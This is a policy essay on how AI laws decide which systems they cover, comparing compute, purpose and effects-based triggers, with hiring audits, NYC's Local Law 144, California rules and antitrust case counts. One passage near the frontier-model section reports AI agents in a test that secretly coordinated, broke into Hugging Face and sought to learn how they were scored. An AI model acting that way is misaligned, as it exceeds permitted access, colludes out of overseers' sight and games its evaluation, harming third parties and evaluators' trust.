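In the hiring example, the vendor needs to know whether the law covers its model before the first sale, so it can prepare the documentation. The employer needs to know whether it has to give notice before applications arrive. A regulator needs at least a rough answer when choosing which employers to inspect, and a rejected applicant needs to know while there is still time to complain. A judge may consider the same question three years later, with documents and expert witnesses that nobody had at the start.

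### Frequent use favours rules

Kaplow, whose 1992 article distinguished rules from standards by when lawmakers settle their content, also explained why the case for a rule is stronger the more often people will apply the law. Lawmakers do the extra work of writing a rule once, whereas firms and courts have to work out what a standard means for them each time they apply it.

Suppose a precise definition of "materially influence" would cost Colorado $2m more to write than the present standard, but would save each employer $500 in legal advice. The savings would cover the extra cost once 4,000 employers had used the definition. If new software forced the attorney general to rewrite it every two years, 4,000 employers would have to use each version for the savings to cover its cost. *The Rule of Reason as a Discovery Procedure* (Manne, 2021) quotes an older economic argument that the more detailed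 a rule is, the more often lawmakers have to change it.

By this reasoning, hiring suits a rule because many employers use similar software for similar decisions. But a country may have only a few dozen AI systems that help run its national power grid, and a regulator could examine each one under a general standard for less than it would cost to write good rules.

### How rule-of-reason cases end

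American antitrust law offers the longest record of courts applying an effects test. *The Real Rule of Reason* (Carrier, 1999) examined 495 final judgments under the rule of reason from 1977 to 1999. In 84% of them, the plaintiff lost because it failed to show a significant harm to competition. In 3%, the defendant lost because it lacked a legitimate justification, and at most 1% were decided on whether the restraint was necessary or a less harmful one would have worked. Judges weighed harms against benefits in only 4%, although most lawyers thought this was the essence of the test.

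A decade later, Carrier (2009) repeated the exercise in *The Rule of Reason*. A search for federal antitrust decisions containing the phrase "rule of reason" produced 738 cases, 222 of which ended in a final ruling under the test. The plaintiff failed to show harm in 215 of these (97%). Judges weighed harms against benefits in five, usually briefly. Defendants won every case except the federal government's against Visa and MasterCard, which had forbidden their member banks to issue American Express or Discover cards.

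Carrier and Lemley (2025), in *Rule or Reason?*, add a later count, in which courts weighed in only one of 180 cases between May 2009 and February 2021. This brings the total since 1977 to 26 of 897 cases.

These counts suggest that an effects test can take judges fairly little work, because they can usually stop once the plaintiff has failed to prove harm. They also take shortcuts. In 66 of the 215 cases that ended at that point in Carrier's second survey, the judge found that the defendant lacked market power and did not discuss the effects of its conduct. Carrier and Lemley think judges do this because they aren't experts in economics and weighing effects looks hard to them. They object that the shortcuts themselves rely on economic judgments, which are often wrong.

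Carrier included only final rulings, so the counts omit plaintiffs who defeated a motion to dismiss and then settled for a large sum. This gap is serious because almost every antitrust case settles, as *Not Treble Damages* (Connor and Lande, 2015) reports. *Toward an Empirical and Theoretical Assessment of Private Antitrust Enforcement* (Davis and Lande, 2013) studied 60 large private cases, nearly all settled, in which victims recovered at least $33.8bn in total. Most of the recoveries were under the rule of reason. Davis and Lande looked for cases that had produced large payments, so their sample can't show how often plaintiffs succeed, but it does show that a win rate of one in 222 is misleading.

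Nobody can count the cases that plaintiffs never filed. The legal scholar Ramsi Woodcock argues that the rule of reason costs so much to enforce that it amounts to an exemption for conduct that agencies can't afford to investigate. Manne accepts that the test is expensive and leaves firms less certain of the law, but denies that a low number of cases or victories proves Woodcock's point. Firms may have learned to avoid harmful conduct, or per se rules may already cover the most harmful conduct and leave only doubtful cases for the rule of reason.

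The counts therefore can't show whether judges reached the right answers. They are better evidence of how much depends on who has to prove harm. If a regulator had to prove that a hiring model was harmful before oversight duties applied, many harmful models would probably escape for lack of data. If employers had to prove that their models were harmless, many harmless models would be covered for the same reason. The burden of proof will probably matter more than the definition of harm, so it deserves more of a drafter's time.

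### What California saved by narrowing its definition

People often quote California's official estimates as evidence that a broad trigger is expensive. In August 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) estimated that its draft privacy rules would cover 52,326 businesses and cost them $3.5bn in the first year, or about $67,000 each. It put the average cost after that at $1.0bn a year.

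But the rules covered much more than automated decisions. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, submitted comments that called the estimate too low and broke it down as follows:

| Part of the rules | First-year cost |
| --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity audits | $2.1bn |
| Notices and opt-outs for automated decisions | $0.8bn |
| Updates to existing rules | $0.4bn |
| Risk assessments | $0.2bn |

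In May 2025 the agency proposed a narrower draft that excluded software whose output a person properly reviews. The agency projected that this draft would cut businesses' first-year costs by about $2.25bn, or 64% (National Law Review, 2025). That would leave a cost of roughly $1.25bn.

The new definition can't account for most of this saving. In the same draft, the agency eased the cybersecurity audits, changed the risk assessments and dropped its separate provisions on AI. Even if the definition had eliminated all spending on automated decisions and risk assessments, it would have saved only $1.0bn. On CalChamber's breakdown, at least $1.25bn of the saving must have come from elsewhere. The definition probably saved much less than $1.0bn, because businesses that let software decide alone still have to comply.

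The estimates also don't isolate what a business spends on finding out whether the duties apply to it, which is the cost that matters for judging administrability. They consist mostly of wages and payments to contractors for carrying out the duties, such as programming websites and performing audits. Narrowing a definition can reduce the cost of carrying out the duties while increasing the cost of finding out whether they apply. Under the earlier Californian draft, the hiring employer only had to know whether its recruiter used the score as a key factor, but under the final rules it also has to judge whether her review is good enough to count.

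The official figures also don't show whether narrowing the definition was worthwhile. The California Department of Finance (2024) estimated the benefits of the original draft at $1.5bn in the first year and an average of $18.6bn a year over ten years, but attributed the first-year benefits mainly to fewer cybercrimes. A fall in cybercrime doesn't indicate what applicants and borrowers lost when the agency reduced its coverage of automated decisions.

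### Deciding whether a use is on the list

A purpose-based trigger is easy to apply to the hiring model, but other products are much harder to classify. In the draft EU guidelines on high-risk systems, the part on Annex III alone is almost 150 pages long. The European Commission split the guidelines into three files so that firms need not read all of them. It warns that its examples are not exhaustive and that it may update them.

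A long guide can be useful because the Commission has to work out each example only once, and thousands of vendors can then look up the product most like theirs. This is the saving Kaplow had in mind. The Commission's delay in publishing the draft, from February to May 2026, is harder to defend. A vendor preparing for December 2027 has to choose its training data and design its record-keeping well before then, and still has only a draft.

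Surveys from before the Act was final suggest how much firms needed the help. In 2023 appliedAI, a Munich organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business under the proposed law. It judged that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, but it could not tell whether the other 40% were. Employment was one of the areas with many unclear cases. In an earlier survey by appliedAI and its partners, about a third of 113 AI start-ups expected their products to be high-risk, whereas the Commission had assumed that 5% to 15% of systems would be.

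Firms that were worried about the law may have been more likely to take part, and legislators added exemptions after the surveys were done. So 40% is a poor estimate of today's uncertainty. But even if the guidelines have halved that figure, vendors would still need legal advice to know how the law applies to one system in five, and some would guess instead of paying for it.

### How many applicants an effects test needs

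An employer can apply the four-fifths rule, the 80% threshold in the American guidelines of 1978, by dividing one group's selection rate by another's. The division takes seconds, but finding out whether a low ratio is due to the model or to chance takes far longer.

Suppose a hiring model advances 20% of men and 16% of women in the long run, a ratio of exactly 0.8. To work out how many applicants an employer needs to detect this gap, a statistician chooses two error rates. A 5% significance level means that if there were no real gap, the test would wrongly report one 5% of the time. Power of 80% means that the test will detect the real gap 80% of the time and miss it otherwise. With equal numbers of men and women, the usual approximation for the number needed in each group is:

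*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The expression in square brackets measures how much the rates vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the gap between them. *n* is about 7.85 × 0.2944 ÷ 0.0016, so the employer needs roughly 1,440 men and 1,440 women.

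Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a small gap requires a very large sample. The table shows the results for the hiring employer, which receives 40 applications a day, half of them from women.

| Selection rates | Ratio | Applicants needed per group | Time to collect them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% and 14% | 0.7 | 610 | 6 weeks |
| 20% and 16% | 0.8 | 1,440 | 3½ months |
| 20% and 18% | 0.9 | 6,040 | 14 months |
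| 2% and 1.6% | 0.8 | 17,300 | 3½ years |

The last row might describe job offers rather than places on the shortlist. The ratio is the same as in the second row, but offers are so rare that the employer needs twelve times as many applicants. If a drafter writes "selection rate" without naming the stage, the test could therefore take years instead of months.

Most employers are much smaller. A firm with 200 applicants a year, half of them women, would need more than 14 years to collect 1,440 applicants of each sex. If it ran the test after one year, it would have only about a one-in-nine chance of detecting the gap between 20% and 16%.

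The firm could skip the significance test and calculate only the ratio. But even if its model were fair and advanced 20% of both groups on average, the women's rate would fall below four-fifths of the men's in about one year in five. The 1978 guidelines allowed for this by letting agencies disregard a low ratio that was based on small numbers and was not statistically significant. Such a ratio would be very weak evidence of discrimination. It might be tolerable as a trigger for a light duty, except that the firm could move in and out of the law's coverage from year to year without changing anything.

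Small groups cause the same difficulty within large firms. If an ethnic minority makes up 10% of applicants, an employer needs about 750 applicants from the minority and 6,700 others to detect a difference between selection rates of 20% and 16%. An employer that checks many groups should also expect false alarms. With ten independent comparisons at the 5% significance level, a perfectly fair model has a 40% chance of failing at least one.

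A vendor could help by combining results from all its customers, since 50 firms with 200 applicants each produce as much data as the hiring employer. But it needs to compare men and women within each firm before averaging the results, because pooling all the applicants can produce a misleading gap. Suppose one customer receives applications from 800 men and 200 women and advances 30% of each group, while another receives applications from 200 men and 800 women and advances 10% of each. The pooled figures would show 26% of men advancing but only 14% of women, although neither firm treated them differently. Even with this method, a good average could hide one customer whose recruiters use the scores badly.

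No amount of data can solve the timing problem when a duty must be met before the software is used. The employer in the hiring example would have judged nearly 2,900 people before it could tell whether it should have warned them about the software.

### Getting data on protected traits

The calculation also assumes that the employer knows each applicant's gender, but applicants can usually decline to state it. If 40% decline, the employer needs about 4,800 applicants instead of 2,900 to detect the same gap. If those who decline tend to fare differently from those who answer, the result may be wrong however many people apply.

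Effects by ethnicity, health and religion are harder to check, particularly in Europe, where the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process it when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. A legislature that adopted an effects-based trigger would have to give similar permission to firms that don't yet know whether the law covers them. Many firms that cause no harm would then be asked to hold sensitive records to help identify those that do.

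American lenders generally may not ask about race when someone applies for a loan other than a mortgage. Regulators have instead estimated applicants' race from their surnames and addresses. This lets them look for broad patterns, but it misclassifies some people. Those errors usually make a real gap between racial groups look smaller and so harder to detect.

### When a form-based trigger becomes expensive

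A form-based trigger needs none of this data, but it becomes expensive to apply once a person's involvement has to be meaningful.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, a collection of its replies to public comments, records disagreement over one definition. Some commenters welcomed the narrower definition as more workable. Others found "human involvement" too vague and proposed changing "relevant" information to "necessary" information, arguing that a reviewer could never be sure of having considered everything relevant. The agency kept "relevant" but explained that the reviewer doesn't have to consider "all" information.

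Another commenter feared that businesses would do the bare minimum and wanted the rules to require enough time and resources for review. The California Privacy Protection Agency replied that its definition already covered this, because analysing the software's output includes spending the necessary time on it. That reading is reasonable, but an employer whose recruiter spends 90 seconds on each application still can't tell whether that is enough. The agency added that a business can't "self-certify out of coverage". The employer therefore has to judge for itself whether the rules cover it, and may learn years later that the agency disagrees.

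Testing the recruiter with planted errors would give a clearer answer in some cases. About 20 planted errors per recruiter would be enough for an employer to distinguish one who catches 45% of errors from one who catches 5%. Distinguishing 45% from 35% would take about 370 per recruiter, or nearly four years' worth at the rate of 100 a year suggested earlier. Since neither the Californian nor the European definition sets a minimum catch rate, even a precise result would leave room for argument.

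At the same rate, the firm with 200 applicants a year would plant only two errors a year. Even if it employed an excellent recruiter, it couldn't show statistically that her review was meaningful, just as it couldn't show that its model was fair. But it knows that it bought the software to screen job applicants. For small employers, the software's purpose is therefore a much better basis for a trigger than the quality of their review or the effects of their model.

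## Testing how the trigger can be evaded

A trigger that is easy to apply may also be easy to evade. In the hiring example, a recruiter who spent two seconds confirming each of the year's 10,000 results would need about five and a half hours, which would cost $167 at $30 an hour. If her sign-off exempted the employer from a duty costing $100,000, the figure in the earlier illustration, the employer would save almost $600 for every dollar it spent on her time.

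A drafter can make evasion more expensive by requiring meaningful review. If the recruiter spent five minutes on each application, her time would cost $25,000 a year. Some employers would pay that to avoid the duty, and their applicants might benefit. But an employer that only pretended to review applications would save nearly all of that money, and a regulator would struggle to detect the pretense because software can record how long an application stayed open but not whether anyone read it.

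Claiming to have a reviewer is even easier. Wilson and colleagues point out that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, left out systems in which a person played a role. They argue that this encouraged companies to describe a system as having a "human in the loop" without explaining what the human did. Their argument is about incentives, though, and showing that firms act on them is much harder.

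### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144, which took effect in New York City in July 2023, relies on employers to decide whether it covers them. It applies to software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. An employer with such software must have an independent auditor test it for racial and sex bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates, but the software doesn't have to achieve any particular result.

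According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's law covers an employer that relies on hiring software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. An employer that gave the software's score and an interview equal weight could therefore argue that it was exempt. A regulator could reply that the score alone had decided who got an interview, but would first have to learn how the employer made its decisions.

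In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit.

These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use such software, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have decided, rightly or wrongly, that the law doesn't apply. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Another used such software elsewhere but had chosen not to use it for New York jobs. That employer avoided the duty by changing how it treated applicants, which legislators may find acceptable.

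There is better evidence that some employers hid their results. *Auditing Work* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners. Wright and colleagues report that several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of software the law covered and then declined to publish it. Publishing a poor result could help someone sue for discrimination. But these clients had accepted that the law applied to them, so they were breaking it rather than escaping its trigger. The evidence is consistent with widespread evasion of the trigger, but nobody has shown that it happened.

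The city did little to investigate. DLA Piper summarises a December 2025 audit by the State Comptroller, which covered the law's first two years. The city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75% of them never reached the agency.

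Weak enforcement makes even a large fine a poor deterrent. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If complying cost $100,000, an employer facing that fine would expect to save money by ignoring the duty unless it put the chance of being fined above 18%. That chance may now be rising. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more staff, a new research and analytics division, and a particular interest in algorithmic decisions.

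### Insurance doctors and human drivers

In many American states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months using a system called PxDx. According to company documents, they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, in Becker's Payer Issues, repeats a former Cigna doctor's account of submitting 50 denials in ten seconds.

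Doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 denials need 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each would take 25,000 hours, or about two months of full-time work for 75 doctors.

Cigna called ProPublica's report "riddled with factual errors", according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*. Cigna complained, for instance, that ProPublica had described refusals to pay as denials of care. ProPublica replied that its story had not said this and had quoted Cigna's statement that the denials concerned payment. Two Cigna members filed a class action in California that July.

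If the documents are accurate, they are strong evidence that the review was nominal, because nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds. They don't show that Cigna used doctors to escape a trigger, since state law required a doctor's review anyway. But the same sign-off could help an insurer argue that its decisions were not solely automated.

Driver-assistance systems raise the problem differently because the human's role is part of the product. The engineering body SAE International grades vehicle automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises constantly. From Level 3, the driver can stop supervising in at least some conditions. California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles start at Level 3 and have long required companies to get a permit and report how often a person had to take over.

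In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit. It argued that the cars weren't autonomous under state law because an employee had to monitor them. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week. Uber moved its cars to Arizona, where one of them killed a pedestrian in 2018 while the employee at the wheel was looking at a phone.

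Uber clearly tried to avoid the trigger in this case, since it defended the attempt in public. It may have believed its reading of the law, but the employee was there only because the technology was unfinished.

Tesla's case is less clear. In late 2020 it told the same department that the city-driving feature of its "Full Self-Driving" package was Level 2 and would still be Level 2 on final release. The feature therefore stayed outside the testing rules, while Elon Musk was telling investors that Tesla's cars would soon drive themselves. This is consistent with evasion, but the classification was defensible because SAE levels depend on the role the manufacturer designs for the driver, and Tesla required its drivers to supervise.

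American federal regulators avoided this dispute in 2021 by ordering manufacturers to report certain crashes involving either Level 2 systems or more automated ones. The reporting thresholds differ, but a manufacturer can't escape the duty altogether by keeping a human supervisor.

### Contracts written around *Schwinn*

Manufacturers had similar opportunities under the *Schwinn* test of 1967, which depended on who owned the goods. A company could avoid the per se rule by supplying its wholesalers on consignment, keeping ownership until a customer bought the goods.

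Changing the contracts did add expense, because a manufacturer that supplies goods on consignment has to finance the stock and bear the loss if nobody buys it. Schwinn itself took over much of its wholesaling after the ruling. Some wholesalers therefore lost the business altogether because of a rule that protected their freedom to sell where they liked, since a company that does its own wholesaling has no independent wholesalers to restrain.

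How many manufacturers made these changes because of *Schwinn* is hard to establish, since consignment and in-house distribution also have ordinary commercial advantages.

### Gaming an effects test

Effects tests can also be manipulated, because someone has to choose the data and the method. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 Local Law 144 audits they could find up to November 2024. They describe many weak methods, but their evidence does not show that anyone chose a method to hide bias. Many unflattering figures still reached the public. In 53% of the audits, at least one group's rate was below four-fifths of the comparison group's.

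The easiest way to avoid reporting a gap is not to collect the data that would reveal it. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Suppose 200 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women advance, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9, and another 500 applicants haven't stated their sex. If those 500 were all women, the ratio would be 0.6 if the model had rejected them all, because the women's rate would drop to 12%, and about 2.3 if they had all advanced.

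Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits of this kind and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under a deliberately extreme assumption about the missing applicants. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

An effects test can also lose its data without any action by the employer. New York takes its race and sex categories from a report that employers file with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports* describes the commission's vote to propose abolishing such reports. A drafter would do better to write the categories into the law itself.

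A favourable baseline can make a real gap look smaller. Suppose three groups advance at rates of 30%, 24% and 20%. The third group's ratio is 0.67 against the first group but 0.83 against the second. New York's rules require a comparison with the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1. Yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because auditors differed on which groups to include.

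The choice of data matters as much. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an employer may exclude particular periods from an audit if it discloses the exclusion. Auditors may also use invented "test data" when real data are insufficient, and 16% of the reports used such data. Some of those audits used scores from a random-number generator, which can't show how a model treats people.

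Even the official measure can miss a gap between groups. For software that produces scores, New York's auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off employers use. In the hiring example, 20% of men and 14% of women advance, a ratio of 0.7. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, about 55% of men and 45% of women score above the median, a ratio of 0.83. The model therefore passes the four-fifths rule at the median even though it fails at the employer's cut-off. A vendor could exploit this by supplying only a score and letting each employer set its own cut-off.

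Averages can also hide a harmed group. Suppose equal numbers of white men, Black men, white women and Black women apply, and the model advances 24% of white men and of Black women but 16% of Black men and of white women. Men, women, white applicants and Black applicants each advance at a rate of 20%. The gap appears only when the auditor combines race and sex, as New York requires. In the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied, none of the ratios below 0.8 came from comparing applicants by sex alone.

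New York's rules also let auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which often removes Indigenous applicants from the results. Auditors may also pool data from many employers that use the same software, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that published it.

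Delay is useful to a firm because an effects test takes time. The employer in the hiring example would need about three and a half months to detect a ratio of 0.8. If its vendor released a new version every three months, the employer could argue each time that the old results no longer applied. New York requires an audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023. Some of the 13 follow-ups appeared to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 reports. The employers with no follow-up may have stopped using the software, so the missing reports don't prove delay.

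The EU AI Act generally covers a high-risk system that was on the market before a cut-off date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor could therefore launch early and then avoid major design changes, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

### Closing the gaps

A vendor might try to escape the EU's high-risk list by dividing a hiring product into parts. One module could turn CVs into structured data, another could search them for relevant experience, and a third could convert the results into points. The vendor might claim that the first module performed a narrow procedural task and the second a merely preparatory one.

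Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission would assess the three modules together if their joint outputs "materially influence an individual decision". A module that could claim an exemption alone would lose it in the combined product. The same approach applies to AI agents that pass work to one another. A function stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't contribute to the decision. A tool that only deletes duplicate files might qualify.

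This is a good rule because it ignores a distinction that doesn't affect applicants. It is harder to apply when an employer buys the modules from three vendors and connects them itself, since perhaps no vendor intended them to be combined. The employer could then become responsible as the provider of a new high-risk system. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on that question.

A drafter also has to consider outsourcing. Many entries on the EU's list cover systems that public authorities use. These entries extend to anyone acting on an authority's behalf, because the authority might otherwise escape them by hiring a contractor.

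The European Commission's limits on disclaimers work by making evasion expensive, because a vendor that consistently excludes hiring from all its materials will lose customers who want hiring software. This costs the vendor far more than paying someone to click "confirm", and it makes harmful use less likely.

The main weakness of New York's law was that employers could privately decide they were exempt. In the EU, a vendor that claims an exemption has to document and register it, and the European Commission encourages buyers to check the register. A similar rule in New York would have given the city a list of employers to question, although an employer that denied using such software still wouldn't appear on it.

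The regulator should choose the comparison group, cut-off and period for an effects test before anyone sees the results. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to a public archive and keep old versions available, because they found employers replacing last year's audit with a new one at the same web address. Missing data are harder to handle. A regulator could assume the worst about applicants who don't state their race or sex, but employers might then press them to disclose it.

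### The calculation with evasion

In the earlier illustration, a form-based trigger covered 60 of 100 harmful systems and 180 of 900 harmless ones. Its total cost in millions of dollars was 40*B* + 20, where *B* is the avoidable loss from each harmful system that the trigger misses. Suppose half of the covered firms escape by adding a nominal reviewer. The trigger then misses 70 harmful systems and covers 90 harmless ones. The cost of needless compliance falls from $18m to $9m, while checking the systems still costs $2m, so the total becomes 70*B* + 11.

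| Choice | Total cost ($m) | Cost when *B* = 1 ($m) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No duty | 100*B* | 100 |
| Form-based trigger, no evasion | 40*B* + 20 | 60 |
| Form-based trigger, half of covered firms escape | 70*B* + 11 | 81 |
| Form-based trigger, mainly harmful systems escape | 85*B* + 15.5 | 100.5 |
| Effects-based trigger, no evasion | 20*B* + 49 | 69 |
| Effects-based trigger, 20 harmful systems escape | 40*B* + 49 | 89 |
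| Cover every system | 90 | 90 |

When *B* is 1, evasion raises the form-based trigger's cost from $60m to $81m, which makes the effects-based trigger the cheaper of the two at $69m. With evasion, the form-based trigger is cheapest only when *B* is between about 0.37 and 0.76, compared with 0.33 to 1.45 without it.

Firms with harmful systems may be more eager to evade the trigger because they have more to fear from an audit. The fourth row shows the result if 45 of the 60 harmful systems escape but only 45 of the 180 harmless ones do. When *B* is 1, the form-based trigger then costs slightly more than having no duty, because most of the firms that still comply have harmless systems.

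A fair comparison should assume that firms evade both kinds of trigger. If 20 of the 80 harmful systems that the effects-based trigger would catch escape it through flattering statistics, the cost of that trigger rises to $89m. It is cheaper than the half-evaded form-based trigger only if fewer than 12 of the 80 escape. Covering every system costs $90m in each case, and no firm can avoid coverage by adding a reviewer or choosing a better sample.

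## Choosing a trigger for the most capable general-purpose models

Adding a reviewer or choosing a flattering sample can defeat a trigger based on decisions about people. The most capable AI models can also do serious harm without making any such decisions. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluator METR reported the next month, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

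Article 22 of the GDPR and Colorado's law cover decisions about people, such as whether to give them a job or a loan, and the agents had made no such decision. The EU's list of high-risk uses wouldn't have covered the agents either, because breaking into another company's computers was not their intended purpose.

Legislators who worry about this kind of harm, or about a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, want developers to take precautions before any harm occurs. Most have chosen training compute, a form-based trigger.

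### Counting training compute

A developer can estimate the number of operations in a training run from the model's design. A language model contains parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For the usual kind of model:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each training token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust that parameter. Training a 200-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

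An auditor can check this figure against the hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and developers typically achieve around 40% of that. A cluster of 20,000 such chips would finish this training run in about 17 days and would need nearly five months to reach 10^26 operations.

The total also depends on which work counts. The EU AI Act's recitals include fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data before release. California counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on tasks) or other material changes. Its definition doesn't mention the experiments that developers run beforehand to find a good design, which can use a lot of compute.

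### The European and American lines

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model's particular characteristics make it an exception, but the model remains classified as a systemic risk unless the Commission agrees.

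The European Commission can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider factors such as benchmark results and how widely businesses use the model. It can also change the threshold without a new statute. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026.

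California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), signed in 2025, sets a higher and more rigid threshold. According to the National Law Review, it covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a "frontier model" using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500m in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

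A legislative committee added the revenue test to avoid overburdening small start-ups, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The committee set the threshold at $100m, and legislators later raised it to $500m. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer, according to another Assembly analysis. The state's technology department now reviews the definitions every year and recommends changes to the legislature. So if a model just below the 10^26 compute threshold turned out to be dangerous, California would have no equivalent of the EU's designation route.

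New York legislators passed the RAISE Act, which had a more complex trigger, in June 2025. It used training costs of about $100m as well as compute, and covered some smaller models that cost at least $5m to build, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500m revenue test. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law.

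In October 2023, President Biden also set a federal threshold of 10^26 and ordered developers to report training runs above it. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and no binding federal trigger seems to have replaced it. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes the federal approach as mainly voluntary.

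### What compute gets right

When the California Department of Technology reviews the definitions in SB 53, the law directs it to look for simple tests that developers can apply before they begin training and that outsiders can verify, according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

Compute is a very simple trigger because nobody has to agree on what the model will be able to do. It can also apply early, since developers plan large training runs months in advance. And it has some connection with the danger, because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, whereas the ownership of the bicycles in *Schwinn* had no such connection with competition.

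Training compute is harder for outsiders to verify. A company can't easily hide that it does a lot of training. At $2 an hour for each chip, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140m, and the chips need a large building and a lot of electricity. But outsiders can't see how the company divides its chips among training, experiments and serving customers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of his company's training compute have typically been too high.

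Regulators could compare a developer's figures with those of the company that rents it the chips. California's earlier SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on compute providers. SB 53 and New York's Act place duties only on developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

### Capable models below the line

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) provides the best evidence against a 10^26 line. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used considerably fewer.

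"Most" leaves room for exceptions, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out on the forum LessWrong in a reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's strongest models had exceeded 10^26 operations and that methods discovered in 2026 had made training about three times as efficient. If so, a developer could now match a model that originally took 3 × 10^26 operations with a run right at California's threshold. Outsiders have tended to guess too high, so Nesov's first figure may be an overestimate, but if the strongest models took less compute, developers could more easily match them without crossing the threshold.

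Under SB 53, a company that has trained even one model above the compute threshold counts as a frontier developer, but it would owe no transparency report for a new model below the threshold, however capable that model was. The law would not cover a competitor with equally good methods that had never trained a model above the threshold.

Kaplan's figures weaken the case for the EU's presumption much less, because a model that used a fifth of the compute in California's 10^26 threshold would still be at twice the EU's threshold of 10^25. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the EU threshold. But over a longer period, the EU threshold has the same weakness.

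*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so each year developers need about a sixth as much compute to reach the same capability. The table applies that rate to a compute threshold that legislators set at 10^26 operations and do not update.

| Years since legislators set the line | Operations needed to match a 10^26 model from year 0 | Operations that a run just under the line would have needed with year 0 methods |
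| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

At this rate, a developer could match the original model after about 15 months with fewer than 10^25 operations, down from 10^26. After three years, the cluster of 20,000 chips that took nearly five months to train the original could train an equally capable model in about 16 hours. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the fall from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would take 25 months.

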